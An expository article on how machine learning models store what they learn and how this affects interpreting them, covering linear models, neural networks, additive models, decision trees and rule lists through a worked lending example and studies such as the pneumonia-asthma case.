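# How machine learning models store what they learn, and what this means for interpreting them

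## What a trained model stores and what people ask of it

Machine learning produces a program from examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. A procedure called the learner works through a set of examples, such as past loan applications and whether each loan was repaid, and produces a model, which takes an input and returns an output. The trained model has to store what it has learned. It may store this as a short list of numbers, a diagram of yes/no tests, a collection of past cases, or a file of billions of numbers that no person wrote or can understand just by reading them.

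An ordinary program P always returns the same output P(x) for a given input x. A learning program, as Claude Sammut describes it in *Knowledge Representation: Representation Formalisms in Machine Learning*, also has an internal state q, and its output P(x, q) depends on both x and q. Learning means replacing q with a better q. P may be short, and thousands of different models may share it, so anyone who wants to know what one of them has learned must look at q. A learner can also find patterns only in what somebody chose to measure. If a lender never records how long applicants have been in their jobs, no model trained on its files can use that information directly.

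A small lending rule will serve as an example. A lender asks each applicant four yes/no questions, and the answers are the model's input variables: x1 (steady income), x2 (no past default), x3 (home ownership) and x4 (a long-held account). The lender approves applicants who have a steady income and at least one of the other three, as well as those who have no steady income but have all of the other three. There are 16 possible combinations of answers, and the rule approves 8 of them.

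| | None of x2, x3, x4 | One of them | Two of them | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | refuse (1 applicant) | approve (3) | approve (3) | approve (1) |
| No steady income | refuse (1) | refuse (3) | refuse (3) | approve (1) |

Real credit-scoring models are larger but of the same kind. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the input variables into a probability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO cites interpretability as a reason for this choice.

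### Function, form and decision boundary

The function a model computes is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. For the lender, it pairs each of the 16 applicants with a decision. Two models that agree on all 16 decisions compute the same function, even if they work differently inside.

The form is the kind of object that holds the function. *Data Mining*, a standard textbook by Witten, Frank and Hall, lists tables, linear models, trees, rules, stored instances and clusters. A table is the simplest because it has the same layout as the data. The lender's table would need 16 rows, but a table for thirty yes/no questions would need more than a billion, which is why nearly every practical form is some sort of compression. The form also determines how one reaches a decision, or in the textbook's words, "Representation determines inference method." One looks up a row in a table, computes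 a weighted sum for a linear model, or follows a path down a tree. The loan rule can be written exactly in several of these forms, including a weighted sum and a tree.

Converting a function from one form to another is a research problem in its own right. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs. The trees matched the networks closely, and people could read them. But the match was approximate, and a tree misdescribes the network's function on any input where their outputs differ.

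The decision boundary is a property of the function: the place where the decision changes from one class to the other. If the lender used income in dollars, the boundary would be a point on a scale, and with several such quantities it would be a line or a surface. Here the answers are only yes or no, so the boundary consists of pairs of applicants who differ in a single answer and receive different decisions. Of the 32 pairs that differ in a single answer, 12 receive different decisions. In six of the 12 the differing answer is steady income, and each of the other three variables accounts for two. Readers can check these counts against the table above, and the counts would be the same if the lender had stored its rule as a tree or as a neural network. The form does affect how much work it takes to find the boundary. A network's file contains no list of boundary points, so a person who wants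 the boundary has to derive it from the weights.

### Neurons, weights and activations

A neural network stores numbers called weights and uses them in many copies of one small calculation. Each copy, called a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a stored constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), where z is the total, so negative totals become zero and positive totals stay unchanged. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

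Two hidden neurons are enough for the loan rule:

- A = max(0, x2 + x3 + x4 − 2)
- B = max(0, 3·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 3)
- approve if A + B is at least 1

Neuron A is above zero only when x2, x3 and x4 all hold. Neuron B is above zero only when x1 and at least one of x2, x3 and x4 hold. The network's file contains 13 numbers, counting the zero weight from x1 to A, the two biases and the final threshold. These numbers are the same for every applicant.

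The activations are the values that A and B take for one particular input, and the model does not store them. An applicant who has only a steady income and a home produces A = 0 and B = 1. An applicant who has no steady income but has the other three produces A = 1 and B = 0. The lender approves both, the first because B = 1 and the second because A = 1.

The function doesn't determine the activations either. Suppose we multiply B's bias and every weight going into B by ten, then count B at one tenth in the final sum. All 16 decisions stay the same, but the stored numbers change and B's activations become ten times as large. Someone who interprets a weight or an activation is therefore interpreting one stored network, and another network with identical behaviour may look quite different inside.

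The weights above were chosen by hand, but in practice training finds them. The learner starts with arbitrary weights, runs the examples through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times. Errors at the output are easy to see, but it is harder to work out how much each hidden neuron contributed to them. The usual method, backpropagation, passes the error backwards through the layers. A hidden neuron's share of the error depends on the weight of its connection to the output and on how active it was at the time. After training, the weights stay fixed. Sammut observed that what such a network has learned is stored in a matrix of weights, which a human reader cannot easily inspect.

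A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a block of neurons that processes each position separately. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

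The word "representation" is confusing because it has two meanings. In textbooks, it means the form in which a model stores its knowledge. In current work on neural networks, it usually means a transformed version of the input, such as the activations of a layer. Culcu (2025) gives this second meaning when reviewing that literature in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*. The lender's 13 weights are a representation in the older, textbook sense, while the pair A = 0, B = 1 is one in the newer sense and lasts only until the model processes the next applicant.

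### Three questions about the lender

People want to look inside a model for different purposes, and a form that suits one of them may be useless for another.

Someone who asks why the lender approved a particular applicant wants an explanation of one decision. If the applicant has a steady income and a home, those two answers guarantee approval whatever the other two are, and neither is enough alone. *No silver bullet* bases its test of comprehensibility on explanations of this kind. A person should be able to inspect the model without a computer's help and find a set of input values that is sufficient for the prediction and contains nothing superfluous. There can be more than one such set, even for the toy lender. An applicant with four yeses has four, because a steady income is sufficient with any one of the other three answers, and those three together are sufficient without it.

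*Is there any applicant who would lose an approval by changing a no to a yes?* Answering this requires verification, which means proving that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The loan rule has no such applicant, which can be proved by checking all 32 pairs of applicants who differ in one answer. With thirty questions there would be about 16 billion pairs, so a proof would have to use the structure of the stored model. Forms of stored model differ widely in how much computation that takes.

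*Does the model that the lender actually runs contain anything it should not?* This is the auditing question, and it is the most open-ended of the three because the auditor, usually an outsider, may not know what to look for. The problem could be an unlawful criterion, a hidden exception for certain people, or a simple fault. A model can have good accuracy figures and still be faulty. Lipton recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

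How much an auditor can find depends on access. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs, and could recover the lender's whole function from 16 test applications. But if all of those applications had the same postcode, they would not reveal that the system also uses the postcode. An auditor with white-box access can examine the stored model itself, and could discover this if they can make sense of what is stored.

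### From readable rules to interpretability

People have wanted to read models for as long as the field has had textbooks. Witten and colleagues listed the forms a learner's output can take under the heading "knowledge representation", which suggests that the output is something to consult. Many users wanted to do so, and Cunningham, Humphrey and Witten (1996) remarked in *Understanding what machine learning produces* that these users may care far more about the structure of their data than about predicting new cases.

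In the 1980s two researchers turned this wish into a requirement. Ryszard Michalski, one of the founders of machine learning, treated learning as a search through possible symbolic descriptions in *A theory and methodology of inductive learning* (1983). Because an enormous number of descriptions fit any set of examples, the search needs a preference among them. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) credits Michalski with observing that this preference is typically for simplicity. Michalski also wanted results that an expert in the subject could easily understand. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (1986), Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues tested his system AQ15 in three medical fields. It produced decision rules in a "user-oriented" logical notation, and the rules were as accurate as human experts.

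People don't necessarily find a short logical description natural. *Machine Learning, Clustering, and Polymorphy*, an older conference paper that went online in 2013, tested this with drawings that one of Michalski's programs had divided into groups by simple logical conditions. None of the 13 people in the experiment sorted the drawings into the same groups as the program. Because their task was to sort, the result bears on whether people arrive at such groupings themselves, but not on whether they could use the conditions once somebody had stated them.

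Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, cared most about that second ability. He wrote that an expert system, a program that applies a stock of if-then rules, can explain itself "somewhat trivially but quite effectively" by displaying the rules it has just used. He also spoke of a "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes as the class of programs whose balance of storage and computation suits human understanding. People can't remember a giant table, even though using it takes almost no computation, and they may be unable to carry out all the steps that a very short program requires.

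In 1988 Michie set out three criteria for machine learning. A learner is weak if its predictions improve with more data. It is strong if it also states its hypotheses in symbols, and ultra-strong if it can also teach a hypothesis to people so that they perform better than by studying the data alone. Comprehensibility was harder to measure than accuracy, and according to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), definitions of the field rested on accuracy alone by the 1990s, which favoured statistical methods.

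To address this, they modelled a measure on school reading tests. People study a learned program briefly, give it back, and then classify new cases. Their average score is the program's comprehensibility. In one experiment, participants could not work out a relational concept from examples but applied it correctly after reading a learning system's definition of it. This fits with the failed sorting of the drawings, since a rule can be hard to discover and still easy to use. Muggleton and colleagues also found that comprehension depended on both a program's complexity and whether it contained anonymous symbols. The lender's rule, for example, would be harder to follow if nobody said that x3 meant owning a home, although the function would be the same.

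By 2016 neural networks had taken over much of the field, and papers routinely called one model interpretable and another opaque without saying what they meant. Lipton separated three things that a claim of transparency might mean:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the stored model and work through every step to the output in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input variable, stored number and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
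- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the learner, for instance well enough to prove that training will settle on a unique solution.

He distinguished all of these from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a decision without showing how the model reached it. Such an explanation can be plausible but misleading.

Later writers have departed from Lipton's definition of the third notion, algorithmic transparency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats the three notions as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can simulate a ten-word rule even if nobody understands the training procedure that produced it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies algorithmic transparency to the route from input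 to output, which must be fully open to scrutiny. Read literally, that would include any neural network whose weights are available, since every multiplication can be inspected, but Lipton gave deep learning as his example of a method that lacks algorithmic transparency.

Lipton also concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A decision tree can have too many branches for anyone to take in, even though any single decision follows one short path. A linear model may need heavily processed input variables to match a network's accuracy, and its weights then apply to quantities that mean little to anyone. Even a weight on a familiar quantity can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or a weak immune system. Lipton therefore held that a compact neural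 network could be more transparent than a linear model with a very large number of input variables.

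## Linear separators and additive scores

Lipton's doubts about linear models concern the way people read their weights, since the stored object itself could hardly be simpler. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, define a linear model on yes/no inputs as a pair (w, t), where w is a list with one weight per input variable and t is a threshold. The model multiplies each answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) by its weight, adds up the products, and returns yes if the total is at least t. Five numbers are enough for the lender's rule:

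2·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 3

A steady income is worth 2 points, so an applicant who has one needs only one other yes to reach 3. An applicant without a steady income has to answer yes to every other question.

### The flat boundary

Textbooks often write the same test as w·x + b ≥ 0, where w·x is the weighted sum and the constant b is −t. The decision boundary is the set of points where this score equals zero. It is a straight line for two quantities, such as income and debt, a plane for three, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent, for more. The boundary is flat because each weight is constant, so an extra thousand dollars of income adds the same amount to every applicant's score.

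The list w also gives the direction at right angles to the boundary. Moving one unit in that direction raises the score by ‖w‖, the length of w (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The distance from a point x to the boundary is therefore |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The lender's totals are all whole numbers, so a threshold of 2.5 gives the same decisions as 3 and keeps any applicant from lying exactly on the boundary. An applicant's distance from the boundary is the score divided by ‖w‖, which here is √7, or about 2.65. An applicant with only a steady income and a home has a score of 0.5 and lies 0.19 from the boundary, while one with four yeses has a score of 2.5 and lies 0.94 from it. Dividing by ‖w‖ matters because doubling every weight and the threshold doubles every score without changing any decisions.

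### How a learner finds the weights

The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron in the late 1950s. It learns by correcting one mistake at a time. Suppose its weights are currently 1, 1, 1, 1 and b is −3, so it approves anyone with at least three yeses.

1. The first applicant has only a steady income and a home. The score is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the model refuses, but the lender's files show an approval. The learner adds the applicant's answers (1, 0, 1, 0) to the weights and adds 1 to b. The weights are now 2, 1, 2, 1 and b is −2, and the same applicant scores 2.
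2. The second applicant has only a home. The score is 2 − 2 = 0, so the model approves, and this time the files show a refusal. The learner subtracts the answers (0, 0, 1, 0) from the weights and subtracts 1 from b.

The weights are now 2, 1, 1, 1 and b is −3, which is the lender's rule. The perceptron will make no further mistakes, so it won't change the weights again. If some linear separator fits all the examples, the perceptron always reaches one after a finite number of corrections; otherwise it keeps changing its weights forever.

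Logistic regression, the method FICO uses, keeps the weighted sum but turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Rearranging this gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = score. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds, so the score is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Each weight is the change in log-odds when its variable rises by one and the others stay the same. If the weight is 1, that rise multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

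The effect of a one-point increase in the score on the probability depends on the starting score. Going from −2 to −1 raises the probability from 12% to 27%, but going from −5 to −4 raises it only from 0.7% to 1.8%. Unlike the perceptron, the learner adjusts the weights after correct answers as well as wrong ones, each time in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome.

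### Two sets of weights for one rule

The lender could also store its rule like this:

3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 4

A steady income is now worth 3 points, and any other yes adds at least the 1 point still needed. Without a steady income, three yeses add up to exactly 4 points, and two add up to at most 3. The two formulas therefore agree on all 16 applicants. But the second gives x2 (no past default) twice the weight of x3 (home ownership), even though swapping an applicant's answers to any two of x2, x3 and x4 never changes the lender's decision.

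A perceptron could stop at either formula. If it started with weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and b = −3, it would wrongly approve an applicant whose only yes was to x2. Correcting this would give 3, 2, 1, 1 and b = −4, the second formula. A clean record would then have twice the weight of a home only because of where the perceptron happened to start.

A variable's weight therefore doesn't measure its importance. By the earlier count of boundary pairs, steady income matters three times as much as each of the other variables. But the first formula gives it only twice the weight of each of the others, and the second gives it 1.5 times the weight of a clean record and three times the weight of each of the rest. Distances from the boundary also depend on the formula. With the second formula and a threshold of 3.5, an applicant with a steady income and a clean record is three times as far from the boundary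 as one with a steady income and a home. With the first formula, they are equally far from it.

Even an input with a huge weight may not settle a decision by itself. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 yes/no inputs in which the first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. When all 1,000 answers are yes, it takes the first answer plus any 250 others to guarantee the decision. Yet if the other 999 answers were random, the first would be enough with a probability of at least 0.999999. Whether the first answer explains the decision depends on whether an explanation must guarantee the decision or only make it very likely. In a linear model, the smallest set of answers that guarantees the decision is easy to find, because one can add inputs in order of how much they help.

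### Units, correlated variables and noise

Weights also depend on units. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) uses a linear model of New York apartment prices that adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The bathroom weight is 350 times the area weight, but in a one-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, the area adds $726,000 and the bathroom adds $350,000. Measuring area in square metres would raise its weight to about $10,800 and leave every predicted price unchanged.

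The sign of a weight depends on how the variable is coded. If the lender asked about a past default instead of the absence of one, the weight of 1 would become −1 and the threshold would fall to 2, but the decisions would be the same. A variable's contribution to a decision is its weight multiplied by its value, so it can have the opposite sign to the weight. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) illustrate this with a linear explanation of a borrower's 8% interest rate. The weights are −0.03 for a low debt ratio and −0.11 for a credit history of at least ten years, and each condition counts as +1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't. The borrower has low debts, which contribute −3 percentage points, but a short history, which contributes +11.

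Correlated variables cause more serious trouble. A larger version of the apartment model, with eight input variables, has a negative weight on the total number of rooms. The model already counts bedrooms and bathrooms, so this weight compensates for the overlap and doesn't show that buyers dislike rooms. In the extreme case, suppose that every past applicant either owned a home and had a long-held account or had neither. Weights of 1 and 1 on these two variables would then give the same totals as 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. These models would be equally accurate on the lender's files, but they could disagree about a new applicant who owns a home and has just opened an account.

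A variable can even receive a large weight when it is unrelated to what the model predicts. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a simple example from brain recording in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel picks up the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, so x1 = s + d. A second channel picks up only the disturbance, so x2 = d. The best model recovers the signal by computing x1 − x2 = s, which gives the channels equally large weights of 1 and −1. A researcher who read these weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains the signal.

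In the next example, the first of two channels has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition that the researchers want to detect, and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first because the noise in the two channels is correlated.

Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age receives a weight even though age alone carries no information about the disease. The problem also affects more elaborate models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that it extends to common methods for explaining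 them.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose interpreting the covariance between each input variable and the model's output instead of the weights. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. In both of their examples, it is correctly zero for the second channel. Weights and covariances are proportional only if the input variables are uncorrelated, which the researchers say hardly ever happens in real brain data.

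The remedy helps with questions about the world, though, such as where a surgeon should cut, which require the covariances. An engineer checking the model may instead want to know what happens when a sensor fails, and that requires the weights. The model that computes x1 − x2 does use x2, so a fault in the second sensor would change its output.

### What no weighted sum can express

Some rules have no linear form at all. Suppose the lender flags an application for a fraud check when exactly one of two statements is true: the applicant claims to have a job (u), and the employer confirms it (v). This function is called exclusive-or. A linear model with weights p and q and constant b would have to meet four conditions:

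- neither is true, so don't flag: b < 0
- only u is true, so flag: p + b ≥ 0
- only v is true, so flag: q + b ≥ 0
- both are true, so don't flag: p + q + b < 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives p + q + 2b ≥ 0. Adding the first and fourth gives p + q + 2b < 0. No numbers satisfy both, so a perceptron trained on this rule never stops changing its weights.

With two yes/no inputs, 14 of the 16 possible functions are linear separators, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. The share falls quickly as inputs are added. With four inputs, 1,882 of the 65,536 possible functions are linear separators, including the lender's original rule.

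One way around the limit is to add an input variable, the product u·v, which is 1 only when both statements are true. The test u + v − 2·u·v ≥ 1 then flags the right applications. Somebody has to think of the product, or a learning algorithm has to search for it. Another way is to use a neural network, whose hidden neurons compute new quantities from the inputs. Researchers also fit linear separators to a network's activations to test whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover some property of the input.

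### One curve per variable

A single weight per variable is a crude description of something like age, which may make little difference to a person's health for decades and then a great deal. An additive model stores a whole curve for each variable instead:

score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

To make a prediction, the model adds up the heights of the curves at the patient's or applicant's values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves alone can't represent exclusive-or, because the same four conditions contradict each other whatever shapes f1 and f2 have. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses a version that also stores a few two-variable terms, which a person can view as heat maps.

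They trained it to predict which pneumonia patients would die, using 46 input variables from the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The finished model had 56 terms, one for each variable and ten for pairs of variables that the learning algorithm selected from 1,035 possible pairs. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. These are log-odds, so the model gives an 86-year-old nearly twice the odds of dying of an otherwise similar 40-year-old, leaving aside the pairs that involve age.

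The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. The additive model with pairs scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, a kind of ensemble. The differences are small, but on this task people could use a model they could inspect without losing accuracy.

### The asthma patients

The fault that Lipton recounted arose in this setting. Asthma patients received prompt and aggressive treatment, which made asthma look like a protection against death. Caruana and colleagues trace the fault to a project in the mid-1990s, in which several teams trained different kinds of model to decide which patients needed a hospital bed. The neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate learner, which produced readable rules, generated the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk.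 According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the American science society AAAS, the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data.

The team could have fixed this error in the networks, for instance by retraining them without the asthma patients, but rejected them because nobody could tell what similar errors they had learned. Pregnant women, for example, may also have received prompt care and so appeared to be safe. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but the team could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

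Two decades later, the additive model learned the same pattern from the old data, and its curve for asthma showed a drop in risk. Caruana and colleagues say this can be repaired by deleting the curve or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it doesn't bias the average prediction, because they had shifted every curve to average zero over the training patients. They also found two patterns that nobody in the 1990s project had noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma.

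The form made the fault easy to see, but recognising it as a fault took medical knowledge. A curve for a less familiar condition could slope the wrong way without anyone recognising the error. The data also can't show how high the redrawn curve should be, because they contain few asthma patients who went without prompt treatment. Deleting the variable and retraining has a different effect from editing its curve. Caruana and colleagues warn that retraining with different variables changes the remaining curves, so part of the asthma effect could move into a related variable such as wheezing.

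Whether the pattern needs repair depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive.

Additive models can also grow too large to read. In a second study, Caruana and colleagues predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 input variables and more than 4,000 terms. That is too many curves to read in practice, so they ranked the terms by how much each one added to a particular patient's score. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays. Lenders use similar rankings to produce the reason codes they send to refused applicants. A ranking explains only one prediction, so an auditor who looked only at rankings could miss a faulty curve that affects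 few patients.

### How people use a model they can see

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people work with its predictions. Across four experiments, 3,800 lay people recruited online estimated apartment prices. They did so with the help of a linear model, except for one group in each of the first two experiments that had no model. The model had either two or eight input variables, and participants saw either its weights and predictions or only its predictions. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from the presentation.

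Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Ten of the twelve test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, including an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced these far too high because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

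People who saw the two-variable model with its weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so it did well on Lipton's criterion of simulatability. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in it on a five-point scale in the first experiment, but not in the second. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model's price than to adjust it.

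The results for the model's large errors were less expected:

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Correction of large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | People who saw the weights corrected less on the most unusual apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the US | Same result |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No significant difference |
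| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | Less correction with visible weights, but only without the warning |

According to the researchers, the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. They also suspected that people who could guess the model's inflated price had anchored on their guess. But the difference still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so that kind of anchoring can't fully explain it. The difference disappeared after a simple warning, which fits the distraction explanation. A later analysis of the first two experiments also fits, because people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

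The participants were lay people pricing apartments with one kind of model, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently. They also had to read the weights while pricing one apartment after another. The researchers had used the same weights under easier conditions. They saw the weight of $350,000 per bathroom, realised that the model would overprice any small apartment with too many bathrooms, and designed their test cases accordingly. They note that this analysis would have been harder with a black box.

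## Decision trees, rule lists and ensembles of trees

A linear model gives an answer the same weight for every applicant. In a decision tree, the effect of an answer can depend on the answers before it. The tree stores a set of tests, each on one input variable, and a decision at the end of every route through them. These end points are its leaves. To classify an applicant, one starts at the first test and follows the branch that matches each answer until reaching a leaf. As a tree, the lender's rule looks like this:

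- x1 (steady income) is yes
  - x2 (no past default) is yes: approve
  - x2 is no
    - x3 (home ownership) is yes: approve
    - x3 is no
      - x4 (long-held account) is yes: approve
      - x4 is no: refuse
- x1 is no
  - x2 is no: refuse
  - x2 is yes
    - x3 is no: refuse
    - x3 is yes
      - x4 is no: refuse
      - x4 is yes: approve

The tree has 7 tests and 8 leaves, whereas the linear form needed only four weights and a threshold. No smaller tree computes the same function, because whichever question comes first, the decision on both branches depends on all three remaining answers, so each branch needs at least three more tests.

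The difference in size can be very large. Suppose a lender asks 19 questions and approves anyone with at least ten yeses. A linear model needs 19 weights of 1 and a threshold of 10, but the smallest tree has 184,756 leaves, because a tree can count yeses only by giving different sequences of answers their own branches. However, a tree can express the exclusive-or rule for fraud checks, which no weighted sum can, using one test on u followed by a test on v along each branch, three tests in all.

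### Why the boundary consists of boxes

For a numeric variable, a test compares the value with a cut point. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives a tree that returns yes or no from a person's age and body mass index (BMI). Below age 18, the answer is yes if BMI is at least 30. The BMI cut point is 27 from age 18 up to 40, and 25 from 40 onwards.

On a chart of age against BMI, this boundary is a staircase. Each test involves a single variable, so it cuts the chart at a right angle to that variable's axis, and each leaf covers a rectangle. With more variables, the rectangles become boxes with more dimensions, but their sides stay parallel to the axes. A rule such as "debt must be below a third of income" has a diagonal boundary, which a tree with separate tests on debt and income can only approximate with many small steps.

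One practical advantage of tests over weights is that a change of units can't be mistaken for a change in importance. If the lender switches from dollars to thousands of dollars, the cut points are divided by 1,000 and every test still means the same thing.

### Building a tree one test at a time

The best-known tree learners, CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993), are greedy. They pick the test that looks best at each step and never revise that choice. CART usually uses Gini impurity to measure how well a test separates the classes. For a group in which two classes have shares p and q, Gini impurity is 1 − p² − q², which is 0 if the whole group belongs to one class and 0.5 if the classes are equally common.

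If all 16 possible applicants serve as training examples, the lender approves 8 and refuses 8, so the impurity starts at 0.5. Splitting on steady income produces one group with 7 approvals and 1 refusal and another with the reverse, each with an impurity of 0.22. Splitting on any other question produces one group with 5 approvals and 3 refusals and another with the reverse, each with an impurity of 0.47. The learner therefore puts steady income first. It then repeats the search inside each group and stops when a group is uniform or too small to split. It often then prunes branches that contribute little.

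Greedy search can miss a pattern that appears only after two tests. In the fraud example, if all four combinations of u and v are equally common, splitting on either statement alone leaves both groups evenly mixed. Neither test seems to help, so the learner may stop immediately or choose an irrelevant variable that happens to match the outcomes in its sample. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that greedy methods might store 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

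### Rule lists and the search for the best one

A rule list stores if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits an applicant decides the case. The lender's rule takes three rules and a default:

1. If x2, x3 and x4 are all no, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if x1 is yes, approve.
3. Otherwise, if x2, x3 and x4 are all yes, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The list is shorter than the tree because one rule can check several answers at once. But a rule can be understood only together with the rules before it. Read alone, the second rule approves everyone with a steady income, which is wrong for an applicant who has nothing else.

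Any rule list can become a tree and any tree a rule list, as Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, point out. Their algorithm, CORELS, replaces greedy choice with a search for the list that has the lowest value of

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

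Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists rule by rule and calculates the lowest value that any continuation could reach. Later rules can't correct earlier mistakes, and every rule adds to the penalty. Suppose the best complete list so far has a value of 0.33. If the first three rules of another list already misclassify 31% of the examples and add a penalty of 0.03, its value can't fall below 0.34, so CORELS discards every list that begins with those three rules.

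When the search ends, it has proved that no better list exists. On records of police stops in New York, with λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in about a hundredth of a second but took about 70 seconds to prove it was the best. The proof covers only the training data and lists built from the 46 conditions the researchers supplied, so another list may be more accurate on new cases.

### Redundant tests on a path

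Leo Breiman, one of the developers of CART, wrote, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote him in *On Explaining Decision Trees* and dispute the assumption behind his claim, that the path to a leaf concisely explains the decision.

An applicant with a steady income, a past default, a home and a long-held account is encoded as (1,0,1,1). The lender's tree approves this applicant along the path x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1. The steady income and the home are enough for approval with or without the default, yet the path, used as an explanation, would give the default as one of three grounds. The values x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 form a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other values are.

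The test on x2 is redundant in explaining this decision, though it is necessary for other applicants. Six of the tree's eight paths contain at least one redundant test, and half of the 16 possible applicants follow one of those six. A path can also leave out a reason. A steady income and a long-held account would have been enough for this applicant, but the path ends before it reaches x4.

Izza and colleagues remove redundant tests by letting one variable on the path take any value and checking whether the opposite decision becomes reachable. For this applicant it works as follows:

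1. Free x3. An applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 could now reach a refusal, so x3 has to stay.
2. Free x2. With x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, every route still ends in approval, so x2 can go.
3. Free x1. A refusal becomes reachable again, so x1 has to stay.

This takes a fraction of a second even for large trees, although finding the shortest sufficient reason of all is a harder problem.

The researchers tested trees from two learning algorithms on 80 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one algorithm and 46.9% with the other. On a lending dataset with nine input variables, 73% and 69% of the paths were redundant, and in both trees these paths covered 80% of all possible combinations of answers. Real applicants may not be spread evenly across those combinations, so the share of actual decisions that follow redundant paths could be higher or lower.

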